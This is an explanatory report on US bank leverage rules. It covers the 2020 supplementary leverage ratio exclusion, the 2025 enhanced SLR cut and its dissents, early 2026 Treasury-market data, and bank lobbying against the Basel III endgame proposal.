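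The senators' alternative to the exclusion was stronger. Banks were still paying dividends and had resumed share buybacks, and the senators argued that regulators should suspend both so that banks could support larger balance sheets with their own capital. A few months of withheld dividends might well cover the hypothetical firm's $3 billion shortfall. The senators thought suspending payouts could support more than $1 trillion of growth. A later Kansas City Fed analysis found that if the GSIBs had kept their 2020 dividends, their average SLR at the end of that year would have been 0.24 percentage points higher. On about $13 trillion of exposure, that is roughly $30 billion of capital, enough to support about $600 billion of growth at a 5% ratio. Halting buybacks would have added to that.

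In a paper reported by S&P Global, Nellie Liang and Patrick Parkinson, an adviser to a large banks' lobbying group, proposed a compromise that would permanently exclude reserves but count Treasury securities again. Reserves do not lose value, while a ten-year Treasury bond loses roughly 8% or 9% of its price if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The Board had defended the 2020 exclusion by saying that both assets are free of credit risk, which is true but leaves out interest rate risk. The trade groups insisted that the two assets be treated the same way.

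On 19 March 2021 the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that the holding-company exclusion would end on schedule on 31 March because the Treasury market had stabilized. The agencies ended the relief for banks on the same date. The Federal Reserve acknowledged the banks' point about growing reserves and promised to ask for comments soon on changing the ratio, but the agencies did not propose a lower eSLR until July 2025.

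### After the exclusion ended

The Treasury market kept functioning after the exclusion ended. The yield on ten-year Treasury securities fell from about 1.7% to under 1.5% over the next three months, which means their prices rose. Many things affect that yield, but a wave of forced selling by banks would have pushed it up.

Money-market funds can lend to the Federal Reserve overnight, and the amount they and others placed there rose from about $130 billion at the end of March to almost $1 trillion at the end of June. This money does not enlarge banks' balance sheets. The end of the exclusion probably contributed to the rise by giving banks less reason to welcome large deposits, but cash was also abundant, and the Federal Reserve made the facility more attractive in June by paying interest.

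New York Fed researchers examined whether the SLR had caused the trouble in March 2020 by comparing dealers that were subject to the ratio with dealers that were not. If the ratio had held the large dealers back, the exempt dealers should have stepped in and bought. Most did not expand their positions and many cut them, as MNI's *SLR Did Not Constrain Dealer Intermediation* reported. This suggests that something else was holding dealers back, but it does not completely rule out the ratio as a cause, because the exempt dealers may have been too small to take over the business.

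In *Assessment of Dealer Capacity to Intermediate in Treasury and Agency MBS Markets*, Federal Reserve economists Cochran, Petrasek and colleagues (2024) treat dealers' internal risk limits and the SLR as the two most important constraints. Firms often set their internal limits with value-at-risk models, so a volatile market can force a dealer to sell even if its regulator has just stopped counting Treasury securities in the SLR.

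The advocacy group Better Markets (2025), which opposes loosening the ratio, cites Federal Reserve research that found the exclusion had a negligible effect on banks' dealing in Treasury securities. The finding fits the headroom in the Kansas City figures, but it could also mean that the relief was poorly designed for the purpose, since it was temporary and its bank-level half came with conditions. Firms have little reason to expand a business for a year if they must hold capital against it afterwards.

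There is a stronger case that the ratio mattered more in later years. *Dealers' Treasury Market Intermediation and the Supplementary Leverage Ratio* (Cochran, Infante and colleagues, 2023) reports that the six largest Treasury dealers all belong to holding companies subject to the 5% standard. Treasury debt has grown by $7 trillion, or about a third, since the start of the pandemic, according to the Financial Services Forum's *Past Due Notice*. If dealers' holdings grow with the market and their parents' capital does not, the ratio will eventually bind even for a parent that exceeds the standard by a percentage point.

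## Lowering the leverage requirement for the largest US banks, 2025 and 2026

In April 2018 the Federal Reserve and the OCC proposed lowering the eSLR by replacing its fixed buffer with one that varied by banking group. They never adopted that proposal. The banking agencies proposed a lower eSLR in July 2025, and the 2025 rule kept the basic design of the 2018 proposal but made a deeper cut.

### The 2018 proposal

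The 2018 buffer was half of a group's GSIB surcharge, the extra risk-based capital that each of the eight groups must hold because its failure would damage the financial system. The Basel Committee's international rules use the same formula. Under this formula, a group that grows or becomes more connected to other firms gets a tighter leverage limit as well as a higher risk-based requirement.

Each US group calculates its surcharge in two ways and applies the higher result to its risk-based capital. Method 1, the international version, scores a group on its size, its links with other financial firms, its cross-border business, its complexity and how hard its services would be to replace. Method 2 replaces the last factor with reliance on short-term wholesale funding and usually produces a higher surcharge. The 2018 proposal used the higher of the two for the leverage buffer, while the 2025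 rule uses only Method 1.

Suppose a group has $1,000 billion of leverage exposure, a Method 1 surcharge of 2.5% and a Method 2 surcharge of 3.5%. The old 5% standard required its holding company to have $50 billion of Tier 1 capital. The 2018 proposal would have required 4.75%, or $47.5 billion, and the 2025 rule requires 4.25%, or $42.5 billion. With a Method 2 surcharge above 4%, the 2018 proposal would have raised the requirement above 5%.

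The agencies tested the 2018 formula on balance sheets from 2024 and published the results in the Federal Register with the final rule. The 2018 formula would have cut the supplementary leverage requirement by an average of 8% for the eight holding companies, compared with 23% under the rule they adopted. For the groups' main banks, the cut would have been 23% under the 2018 formula and 37% under the adopted rule. But the 2018 formula would have slightly raised the holding companies' binding requirements, by less than $2 billion in total, because one group would have needed more capital than before.

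### What the 2025 rule changed

The agencies received about 40 comments on their new proposal and adopted the final rule on 25 November 2025. It took effect on 1 April 2026, but firms could adopt it from 1 January. At current surcharges, the holding companies' standards range from 3.5% to 4.25%, according to BNP Paribas' *United States* (2026), a note by the bank's economists.

An insured bank inside one of these groups has the same buffer as its parent, up to a maximum of 1%. A bank with $1 trillion of exposure, whose parent has a 2.5% surcharge, now needs capital equal to 4% of that exposure, or $40 billion, down from 6%, or $60 billion. Banks used to have a higher requirement than their parents, but now they have the same one, or a lower one if the parent's surcharge is above 2%.

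The July proposal did not cap the buffer, and would have produced bank buffers of 0.5% to 1.25%, according to the law firm Chapman. Several supportive commenters worried that rising surcharges would eventually make the buffer too large, and asked for a cap, for example at the old level of 2%. Another commenter wanted a floor of 1%. The agencies capped the buffer at 1%, but only for the banks. They reasoned that a parent's surcharge partly reflects activities outside the bank. Banks also face lower risk-based requirements than their parents, so an uncapped buffer was more likely to leave the leverage ratio as the binding requirement. The cap increased the estimated cut in the banks' required capital from $213 billion to $219 billion.

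Replacing the loss of "well capitalized" status with limits on payouts as the penalty for the banks could reduce capital by more than the lower percentages alone would. Banks keep a margin above any threshold so that a bad quarter does not take them below it, and the agencies acknowledged that banks may want a smaller margin when the penalty is milder. A bank that held $65 billion against a $60 billion threshold might be comfortable with $42 billion against $40 billion, if no other rule required more.

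The Federal Reserve also lowered the minimum long-term debt that a GSIB's holding company must have, from 4.5% of exposure to 2.5% plus the new leverage buffer. If the holding company fails, regulators can turn this debt into new capital, so that losses fall on investors and the group's subsidiaries can keep operating. For a holding company with $1,000 billion of exposure and a 2.5% surcharge, which gives a 1.25% buffer, the minimum fell from $45 billion to $37.5 billion.

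### Why the cut is so much larger at the banks

The agencies estimated that the rule would lower Tier 1 capital requirements by $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the eight holding companies together and by $219 billion, or 28%, for their main banks. The leverage standard fell substantially for both, but other capital rules limit how far the holding companies' binding requirement can fall.

The table shows this for a holding company and, separately, for an insured bank in a larger group. Each has $1,000 billion of exposure, $840 billion of assets on its balance sheet and a 2.5% surcharge, which for the bank is its parent's surcharge. The holding company has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold capital equal to 12.3% of them, which the agencies give as the GSIB average. The bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold 8.5%, made up of a 6% minimum and a 2.5% buffer.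 The older Tier 1 leverage ratio requires capital equal to 4% of assets for the holding company and 5% for a bank that wants to count as well capitalized.

| Tier 1 capital required | Holding company, before | Holding company, after | Bank, before | Bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary leverage standard | $50 billion | $42.5 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| Risk-based requirement | $49.2 billion | $49.2 billion | $42.5 billion | $42.5 billion |
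| Tier 1 leverage ratio | $33.6 billion | $33.6 billion | $42 billion | $42 billion |
| Binding requirement | $50 billion | $49.2 billion | $60 billion | $42.5 billion |

The holding company's leverage standard falls by $7.5 billion, but its binding requirement falls by only $0.8 billion, or 1.6%, because its risk-based requirement was just below the old leverage standard. The bank's binding requirement falls by $17.5 billion, or 29%. Banks' risk-based requirements include neither the GSIB surcharge nor the buffer based on the Federal Reserve's stress tests, so they were far below the old 6% leverage standard. In 2024 the main banks' leverage requirements were between 128% and 244% of their risk-based requirements, compared with 87% to 111% for the holding companies.

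The bank can pay the $17.5 billion to its parent, but the parent can't pass most of it on to shareholders because the group as a whole must still meet nearly the same requirement as before. The parent can instead move the money to another subsidiary, such as a broker-dealer. Merrill Lynch's broker-dealer made a similar payment to its parent in 2005, after the SEC's capital relief, but Merrill's parent, unlike a GSIB's, had no fixed capital limit of its own.

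That protection depends on the risk-based requirement staying where it is. If regulators later cut it by a tenth, the holding company in the table would need $44.3 billion, 11% less than the original $50 billion. Under the old 5% standard, the same cut would not have reduced the capital it needed, because the leverage requirement would have stayed at $50 billion. The small estimate for holding companies is accurate for the rules of 2025 but is little guide to what would happen if other requirements changed, and regulators have since proposed changing several of them.

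### The case for a lower standard

The agencies objected to the old standard mainly because it was so often the binding one. From mid-2021 to the end of 2024, it was the binding Tier 1 requirement 60% of the time, on average, for seven of the eight holding companies, and 87% of the time for the main banks. In 2024 it was the highest requirement for eight of the nine main banks and five of the eight holding companies, a smaller share of holding companies than the "almost all" the agencies cited elsewhere in the rule.

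A binding leverage ratio gives a firm a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones, and the rule reduces that incentive. By the agencies' figures, a loan with a 100% risk weight needed 5 cents of capital per dollar under the 5% standard. When the risk-based requirement binds instead, the same loan needs an average of 12.3 cents, and a Treasury security held as an investment needs none.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that nobody had chosen this situation. In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2025) published in June, she blamed the high level of reserves in the banking system and liquidity rules that made banks replace loans with safer assets. Safe assets did grow, with US banks' holdings of Treasury securities rising by 264% between 2014 and 2024, to $1.54 trillion, and from 3% to 6.8% of their assets. But the regulators of 2014 had heard this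 warning from the banks and had refused to exclude reserves anyway. They may have underestimated how much reserves would grow, as one commenter argued.

Regulators could also have made the leverage requirement a backstop again by raising the risk-based requirements, as one commenter asked. The agencies instead lowered the leverage standard, partly to match the Basel formula. They argued that international consistency limits a "race to the bottom" among regulators, although in this case it meant lowering the US standard to the international level.

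Stephen Miran, another Federal Reserve governor, voted for the rule but wanted it to go further. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he proposed permanently excluding Treasury securities and reserves from the ratio, partly because liquidity rules require banks to hold them. The agencies had asked for comments on a narrower exclusion, covering only Treasury securities that broker-dealers hold for trading. Many commenters feared that one exclusion would lead to requests for others, and the agencies did not adopt any exclusion.

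One advantage of lowering the ratio instead of excluding Treasury securities from it is that banks must still hold some capital against these securities, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. The agencies calculated that the Treasury securities GSIBs planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 3.6 years, so a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would cut their price by about 7%. A bank with $100 billion of them and $42.5 billion of capital would lose about $7 billion, a sixth of its capital, on assets with a risk weight of zero.

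### The dissents

The Federal Reserve Board adopted the rule over the dissents of Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, and Lisa Cook. Both objected most strongly to lowering the requirement for the insured banks.

In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Cook (2025) made a narrower objection. Cook considered the change at the holding companies reasonable but warned that capital that leaves a bank may not come back when the bank needs it. If the money sits in a foreign affiliate and several parts of the group are losing money at once, the parent may be unable to move it. Cook also wanted an analysis of the combined effect of this rule and the other expected changes to capital requirements, because "well-intended, individually reasonable actions" could add up to a large fall in capital. The example above, in which a later risk-based cut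 suddenly matters, illustrates this.

Barr opposed almost all of the final rule. He had also voted against the proposal, and in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal*, Barr (2025) said he could have supported a much smaller change if regulators had also fully adopted the remaining Basel reforms of the risk-based rules. In his dissent from the final rule, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) also objected that the public never had a chance to comment on the 1% cap.

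The agencies responded to concerns about the banks by saying that a holding company must act as a "source of strength" for them. Barr replied that holding companies have often failed without supporting their banks, as Silicon Valley Bank's did in 2023, and that regulators had still not written the rules on this duty that the Dodd-Frank Act requires. The agencies pointed out that each GSIB must describe in its capital plan how it would support its banks, and that it has a strong business interest in doing so. That interest is weakest when the parent is itself in trouble.

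Barr also said that if risk-based requirements had not limited the reduction, the rule would have lowered holding companies' capital requirements by about $209 billion instead of $13 billion, and those of their banks by about $289 billion. He added that the long-term debt requirement fell by $132 billion, or 16%, so a failing group would have less debt to turn into capital. He overstated the effect when he called the $219 billion a "decline in bank capital". It is a decline in required capital, and actual capital falls only if the banks pay it out or lose it.

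The average GSIB's risk-weighted assets fell from 58% of its total assets in 2015 to about 45% in 2024. Barr sees this as a sign that GSIBs game the risk-based rules, which a leverage ratio should catch. The agencies attribute it to growth in low-risk assets. Treasury securities can explain only part of the decline. Their share of US banks' assets rose by about 4 percentage points over roughly the same period, so even if all the added Treasuries replaced assets with full risk weight, about 9 of the 13 points would remain. Growth in reserves probably accounts for some of the rest. Nobody in the debate has published a breakdown that would settle how much of the decline could be due to gaming.

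The other main disagreement was about where the released capital would go. In a June 2025 statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Bowman said the lower bank standard would let groups allocate capital more efficiently, including to the broker-dealers that trade Treasury securities. Barr agreed that the capital could move but thought firms would use it for whatever earned the most, and Treasury dealing earns little. He expected much of the capital freed at the parent level to go to shareholders. The agencies answered that requirements on the parents had fallen too little for payouts to rise much. The numbers in the table above support the agencies on the parents for now, but they are not evidence that the money will go to Treasury dealing.

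### Does the ratio hold back Treasury dealing?

The agencies' announcement, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025), gave Treasury dealing as its example of business the rule should stop discouraging. The agencies were more careful in the rule itself, writing that its main purpose was to make the ratio a backstop and that they did not aim to create demand for government debt. Still, better Treasury dealing is the most concrete benefit they promised.

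*Leverage Regulations and Treasury Market Participation* (Favara, Infante and Rezende, 2022) studies how leverage limits affect dealers by looking at what happens when companies draw on their credit lines. The bank has already promised the money, so its balance sheet grows without any new decision on its part. Comparing dealers with tight and loose leverage ratios would be a poor test, because a group chooses its own size and may have a tight ratio for reasons that also affect its trading. Suppose customers draw $50 billion, half of which was already counted in the leverage ratio as a commitment. Exposure rises by $25 billion, and a group at the 5% limit needs $1.25 billion more capital unless it shrinks something else by $25 billion. A dealer's Treasury holdings are among the easiest things to shrink.

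The study found that large, unexpected increases in a GSIB's balance sheet discouraged its broker-dealers from participating in the Treasury market, according to the agencies' summary. The effect was stronger for groups with less room above their supplementary leverage requirement. This second result is more informative, because a general cash shortage or panic would not obviously hit those groups harder. However, those groups may also have been closer to their own internal risk limits.

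Other studies also link constraints on dealers to worse Treasury market liquidity, but they identify the cause less precisely. Darrell Duffie and colleagues found in 2023 that measures of Treasury market liquidity worsen as primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the New York Fed, run short of capacity. Falk Bräuning and Hillary Stein reported in 2024 that dealers closer to their leverage requirements or internal risk limits cut their Treasury positions relative to less constrained dealers. Trading volume then fell across the market, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Because both kinds of limit had this effect, relaxing one may only leave a dealer constrained by the other. Dan Li, Lubomir Petrasek and Mary Tian, also in 2024, found that internal risk limits strongly influence how willing dealers are to trade. Because those limits tighten when markets become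 volatile, Barr doubted in his dissent that the rule would help in a crisis.

In normal times the ratio does not seem to have stopped dealers from keeping up with the market. Treasury securities outstanding outside the Federal Reserve grew from $10 trillion to $24 trillion between 2014 and 2024, and primary dealers' holdings grew slightly faster, to $0.6 trillion, staying at about 2.5% of the market. But the dealers' total assets grew by only 29%, so Treasury securities took up a growing share of their balance sheets. That trend could not have continued indefinitely, so the agencies had some reason to act before it ended.

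The agencies estimated that the groups could add $1.1 trillion of reserves or Treasury securities at their banks, or $2.1 trillion of Treasury securities at their broker-dealers, without pushing their Tier 1 requirements above the old level. Before the rule, both figures were close to zero. The $2.1 trillion estimate assumes that dealers hedge all of those securities perfectly, and it is about three and a half times what the groups held for trading. The agencies did not try to predict how far trading conditions would improve, although one commenter asked them to.

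These estimates also assume that firms keep their capital. Suppose the bank in the table holds exactly its old requirement of $60 billion. If it keeps all of that, it can add $360 billion of reserves and Treasury securities before reaching the limit set by the older Tier 1 leverage ratio. If it sends the released $17.5 billion to its parent, it can add only $10 billion. Capital sent elsewhere can no longer support new assets at the bank. This is the reasoning behind Barr's warning that firms that use up their spare capital in good times will have none left in bad ones.

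The arithmetic also shows that the supplementary ratio may now matter little for some banks. The older ratio, which the 2025 rule did not change, constrains the bank that has paid out the capital.

### The first months under the new standard

BNP Paribas' economists published the most detailed early figures in June 2026. Primary dealers' net Treasury positions reached 1.8% of federal debt in March and April, the highest since 2008. The GSIBs' Treasury trading portfolios grew from an average of 3.54% of leverage exposure in 2025 to 4.13% in the first quarter of 2026. The economists concluded that the rule had worked as regulators intended, because dealers had absorbed securities that no one else would buy during the uncertainty over the conflict with Iran.

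The increase is substantial for a single quarter but small compared with the capacity the rule created. Based on the agencies' figures, the eight groups have about $17.5 trillion of exposure. An extra 0.59% of that is roughly $100 billion, about a twentieth of the $2.1 trillion the agencies thought the groups' dealers could add.

The increase is also difficult to attribute to the rule. Groups that had not adopted it early stayed under the old standard until 1 April, so the first-quarter figures cover both standards unless all eight groups switched in January. Dealers also accumulate securities when investors sell heavily, as happened before the rule changed. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury were buying government debt at the time, which may have made dealers more confident that they could resell what they bought. A convincing test would compare groups that adopted the rule in January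 with those that waited, or groups whose standard fell to 3.5% with those whose standard fell only to 4.25%.

Long-term holdings give less support to the hope that banks would finance more of the federal debt. The Treasury securities that GSIBs hold as investments were 6.52% of their exposure in the first quarter, compared with 6.55% in 2025, though JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were exceptions. BNP Paribas attributes this to GSIBs holding these securities mostly in their insured banks, where leverage rules still bind or nearly do. Its economists found that the supplementary standard exceeded the risk-based requirement at four of the nine main banks and roughly equalled it at three others. The agencies had expected it to fall below the risk-based requirement at six of the nine. The two counts are not directly comparable, because they use data from different dates and BNP Paribas added a safety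 margin to each requirement, but in both the leverage standard is more than a backstop at some banks.

The St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* reported that Treasury holdings at US banks as a whole rose in the first quarter of 2026. This is compatible with the flat share at the GSIBs. The St. Louis figures also cover smaller banks, and a group's Treasury holdings can grow in dollars along with its total exposure, leaving the share unchanged.

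On 1 October 2026 Bowman said that banks were using the extra balance-sheet capacity to increase their Treasury holdings (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*, American Banker). The early data support this for the trading portfolios, but at least up to March they show no such increase in the larger investment portfolios at most of the eight groups. Bowman had championed the rule, so her assessment deserves the same caution as Barr's predictions about its failure.

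None of these early figures measures what Barr and Cook worried about most, capital leaving the insured banks. The banks' quarterly filings with regulators will show it, because they list each bank's Tier 1 capital and the dividends it pays to its parent. A bank's leverage ratio could drift down from above 6% because the bank kept its capital and added reserves and Treasury securities, as the agencies hoped, or because it paid large dividends to its parent. If it paid large dividends, the next thing to check would be whether the parent put the money into its broker-dealer, as Bowman expected, or into something with a higher return.

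## How competition and lobbying loosen leverage limits

Since the 2025 rule, risk-based requirements have been the main limit on how far the largest US holding companies can reduce their capital, so disputes over those requirements now also affect leverage. The best-documented dispute began in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when the three banking agencies proposed the Basel III endgame, the last part of the international standards drawn up after the 2008 crisis. The proposal restricted banks' use of their own risk models and added a charge for operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, cyberattacks or failed processes. The agencies estimated that it would raise capital requirements by 16% for banks with at least $100 billion of assets and by 19% for the eight largest, according to American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*.

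In September 2024, after a long industry campaign, regulators planned to cut the proposed increase in capital requirements for the eight largest banks to 9%. Neither the original nor the reduced increase took effect. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed new rules that it expected to lower big banks' requirements by about 4.8%, as the Miami Herald's *Wall Street banks plan final push on capital rules* reported.

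The table applies these averages to the holding company in the earlier eSLR example, which has $1,000 billion of leverage exposure and must hold $49.2 billion under the current risk-based rules.

| Stage | Average change | Risk-based requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | None | $49.2 billion |
| July 2023 proposal | Up 19% | $58.5 billion |
| September 2024 plan | Up 9% | $53.6 billion |
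| March 2026 proposal | Down 4.8% | $46.8 billion |

This company can use the whole 2026 cut only because the 2025 rule lowered its leverage standard from $50 billion to $42.5 billion.

### The threat to move business abroad

Capital costs a bank more than debt. In *The Next Steps on Capital*, the speech that announced the 9% plan, Barr (2024) attributes this to deposit insurance, other government support and the structure of US laws and markets. Suppose capital costs a bank 10% a year and debt costs 4%. If a rule raises the capital behind a $100 million loan from $10 million to $12 million, the loan costs the bank an extra $120,000 a year, or 0.12% of its value. The bank can probably pass this on to a small business with few other lenders, but it will struggle to do so with a hedge fund that can borrow from a French bank instead. The threat to leave is therefore most believable for trading,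 derivatives and repurchase agreements, where margins are thin and customers can switch easily. Leverage limits also affect these businesses most.

Henry Paulson of Goldman Sachs told senators in 2000 that the net capital rule was driving business offshore, and two years later the EU's directive on financial groups gave US firms a concrete reason to fear extra costs abroad. In the debate over the Basel III endgame proposal, some of the warnings came from banks' customers. Latham & Watkins' *Comments on the Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2024), a review of letters to regulators, cites the Association of British Insurers' warning that stricter US rules could push business and its risk to European banks. The US National Association of Manufacturers feared that foreign manufacturers would get cheaper finance than its members. Banks' advertisements made a similar argument about the domestic market,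 that lending would move to less regulated lenders outside the banking system.

Warnings that business will move abroad come from groups with a stake in the outcome, and regulators cannot easily test them. A regulator that loosens the limit never finds out whether the business would have stayed. If it keeps the limit and the warning was right, the business leaves, and the risk may still return through the bank's foreign counterparties.

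### Appeals to match foreign rules

Barr also said that the 2024 changes would bring US rules broadly into line with those of other major jurisdictions. For mortgages, he planned to lower the proposed risk weights to the level in the Basel standard. The agencies had set them higher so that large banks would not gain an advantage over smaller US competitors. He also planned to drop a minimum haircut for some loans of cash and securities, which the Basel standard includes but several other major jurisdictions had not adopted. Both changes would lower US requirements, the first by matching the Basel standard and the second by matching other countries' departures from it.

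Banks have been selective about which Basel standards they support. In 2026 they objected to a charge on unused credit lines, although the Basel Committee designed it. The charge treats 10% of a customer's unused credit-card limit as if the customer had borrowed it. Unused card lines in the US totaled nearly $5 trillion at the end of 2025, so the charge could add as much as $500 billion of exposure before risk weights, though it is unclear how much of the total the rule would cover. Banks now hold no capital against these lines because they can cancel them at any time. Regulators doubt that banks would do so in a crisis, when cancelling would anger customers.

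The Basel standards are meant to be minimums. If US regulators remove rules that are stricter than the standards and also skip parts that other countries have skipped, the minimum becomes a maximum. A common standard still helps regulators resist banks' threats to move abroad, but only if countries also follow the parts that cost their banks money.

### Data and models that the firms control

Regulators rely on banks for much of the data behind a capital rule, and US law makes this dependence a greater weakness. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule if the agency does not explain its assumptions and respond to significant comments. The Bank Policy Institute and three other trade groups used these requirements against the 2023 plan. Their joint letter, which was also a threat to sue, argued that the agencies had generally set risk weights with "no data or analysis"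 while ignoring the loss records they already held, according to American Banker's *Industry says Basel rule violates law if it isn't revised*.

Better data improved at least one part of the plan. Some commenters argued that managing investments for clients had produced small operational losses, and Barr said the evidence supported them, so he planned a lower charge for that business. His plan to make it easier for banks to use their own models for trading risk is harder to judge. The 2023 proposal required tests comparing the profits and losses each model implied with those on the actual positions. Barr planned to phase in these tests over several years so that banks could gain experience and fix gaps in their data. This would help banks that model risk honestly, but it would also delay the discovery of models that underestimate risk, which was the main weakness of the SEC's 2004 rule.

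The Federal Reserve may now depend on industry numbers even more. Christopher Appel, a Federal Reserve official from 2019 until March 2026, was one of many who left that year as the Trump administration overhauled federal agencies, according to Reuters' *Wall St banks turn on each other as capital fight nears endgame* (2026). He joined Better Markets, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. The most precise public estimates of how one part of the 2026 proposals would affect individual banks come from JPMorgan, which stands to lose from that part.

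### Comment letters

Latham & Watkins reviewed 356 letters that regulators had published by 24 January 2024, concentrating on letters from institutions and officials and substantive letters from individuals. It counted 347 that opposed the plan or raised substantial concerns about it, and nine that supported it. Only 47 of the critical letters came from banks. Elected officials sent 89, housing and real-estate groups sent 33, and 37 came from farm, energy and manufacturing groups and other users of derivatives. Of the 237 members of Congress who signed letters, 225 were critical.

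The count makes the opposition look more uniform than it was, because a pension fund that disliked one clause on derivatives counts the same as a trade group that wanted the whole plan withdrawn. It also ignores how many people signed each letter. One of the nine supporting letters had 30 academic signatures, and another came from 12 senators. TIME's *How Big Banks, Ranchers, and Unions Found a Common Foe* reports that much of the outside opposition was "coached and coordinated behind the scenes", so many of the critical letters were not independent judgements. A coached letter can still be sincere, since a builder worried about the cost of a loan may have a real interest that nobody had explained to him before.

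We also can't tell from the letters why the regulators retreated. Several of Barr's changes matched common complaints. He planned to lower the mortgage weights and to keep the weight on tax-credit investments, which pay for much renewable energy, at 100% instead of quadrupling it as proposed. He also dropped a change that would have raised the cost of clearing derivatives for clients. But regulators may have accepted these complaints because there were many of them, because they were right, or because a court might have agreed with them. The critics also didn't get everything they wanted. Latham & Watkins complained in its follow-up, *Barr Speech on the Basel Endgame* (2024), that many comments had gone unaddressed. A more informative study would compare the parts of the plan that drew many complaints with those that drew few, and check whether complaints with new data led to more changes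 than those without.

### Advertising against the Basel proposal

In September 2023 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, started a campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame", with print, radio and online advertisements in Washington and selected other markets, American Banker reported. Goldman Sachs placed its own print advertisements. That autumn Sunday Night Football, watched by nearly 20 million people, carried a commercial made by a non-profit group called Center Forward, which warned that the Federal Reserve's "unnecessary capital rules" would raise prices. Center Forward does not have to name its donors. It spent $15.7 million on all its activities in 2021.

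Much of the advertising was aimed at senators. Five Democratic seats on the Senate Banking Committee were up for election in 2024, including the seat of its chairman, Sherrod Brown, who supported the plan. Senators do not vote on capital rules, but they publicly question regulators and confirm their appointments. TIME described the banks' spending as a seven-figure blitz. Donations to candidates are harder to connect with the outcome, and TIME gave no figures for them.

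A campaign of that size costs the banks little compared with what they could save. For the holding company in the table, the difference between a 19% and a 9% increase is $4.9 billion of capital. If capital costs six percentage points more than debt, the smaller increase saves the company about $295 million a year. The savings go to a few large banks, while any increase in the risk of a crisis falls on everyone, so the banks have a much stronger reason to campaign than anyone on the other side does.

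The Bank Policy Institute also threatened to sue and hired the lawyer Eugene Scalia, according to Axios' *Behind Wall Street's big win with regulators* (2024). Soon after the advertising began, an analyst told American Banker that it was difficult to imagine regulators withdrawing the plan and proposing a new one. A year later, Barr announced that he would recommend a new proposal. Jeremy Kress, a University of Michigan professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, called the result "a nearly complete surrender to the banking industry". Barr said that the 2023 plan had not balanced costs and benefits well enough. Both explanations could be right, since real flaws in the plan would have made it easier for the industry to attack.

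None of this shows how much the advertisements mattered, because they ran at the same time as the letters and the legal threat, while memories of Silicon Valley Bank were fading. The legal threat probably mattered more, because it put the entire rule at risk and the agencies had a weak answer to the complaint about data.

### Research on lobbying and risk

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011), the best-known quantitative study of lobbying before the 2008 crisis, matched financial firms' lobbying with their mortgage lending between 2000 and 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage lending and securitization made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors, and expanded their lending faster.

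The lobbying lenders' loans later did worse. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on payments in areas where these lenders had expanded faster. The lenders' shares underperformed during the rescue of Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, but outperformed when the government announced its bailout. Igan and colleagues found that lobbying lenders were more likely to be bailed out.

A lender that likes risk might both lobby more and lend more recklessly, so the correlation alone says little about cause. In a 2009 version of the paper, Igan and colleagues addressed this in three ways:

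- They checked lobbying on issues unrelated to mortgages. If lobbying were simply a habit of aggressive firms, it should have predicted risky lending whatever its subject.
- They used differences in state laws to compare how lobbying lenders and other lenders behaved as the rules around them differed.
- They used instrumental variables, which means looking only at the part of lobbying explained by some outside factor that should not affect lending in any other way.

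The findings held up in all three checks, which makes it less likely that lobbying was only a sign of a generally aggressive firm. But a lender planning to expand in risky mortgages has a reason to lobby on mortgage rules in particular, and the first check cannot rule that out. Lobbying may also have helped lenders without changing the rules, for example if they expected political friends to rescue them. The study covers mortgage lending and does not test whether lobbying loosened a capital or leverage limit. It therefore supports the idea that firms lobby where they intend to take risks, which is a good reason for a regulator to be suspicious, but it does not estimate how much lobbying changes a rule.

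### Appointments after elections

The 19% increase came from regulators appointed by President Biden, and the 4.8% cut from a Federal Reserve whose supervision is led by Michelle Bowman, President Trump's choice. The Board approved the March 2026 proposals 6–1, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Barr, who had led the 2023 effort and was still a governor, cast the only vote against. Staff estimated that the proposals would lower requirements for common equity, the strictest form of capital, by $20 billion to $21 billion, not counting the eSLR and changes to the annual stress tests.

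Proposals to lower the eSLR also followed changes of administration. Regulators proposed lowering it in Trump's first term, left it unchanged under Biden, and proposed a cut again within six months of Trump's return. The agencies cited the growth of bank reserves as a reason for the cut, but that growth had been visible for years.

Banks treat a friendly administration as an opportunity that may not last. In May 2026 they wanted the rules finished before the November midterm elections, and some in the industry thought it might be a decade before regulators were this sympathetic again. Bowman told banks she did not expect them to repeat the aggressive tactics they had used against the 2023 plan. They had less need for tactics such as football commercials because the appointed regulators were already sympathetic.

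Appointments do not explain everything. The cut from 19% to 9% came under Barr, before the 2024 election. The Republican draft kept the charge on unused card lines, which surprised the banks. An appointee who lowers a limit may also be doing what voters chose and what the appointee believes is right, without being captured by the industry. But a limit meant to hold through a ten-year boom will probably span two or three administrations, and any one of them can lower it.

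### When loosening is a correction

Regulators sometimes loosen a limit because they set it badly. The GSIB surcharge is one example. Under Method 2, the Federal Reserve multiplies measures of a bank's size, complexity and other risks by fixed numbers it chose in 2015 and adds the results. If the economy and a bank both grow by half, this part of the bank's score also grows by half, although the bank is no more important than before. The Board foresaw the problem in 2015 and promised to review the formula periodically. In 2024 Barr proposed updating the numbers and tying them to future economic growth.

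Barr's support makes this change more credible, because he was trying to raise capital requirements at the time. He also wanted corrections that would tighten the rule, including one that would have required banks to report averages over time so that they could not lower their scores by shrinking briefly on the reporting date.

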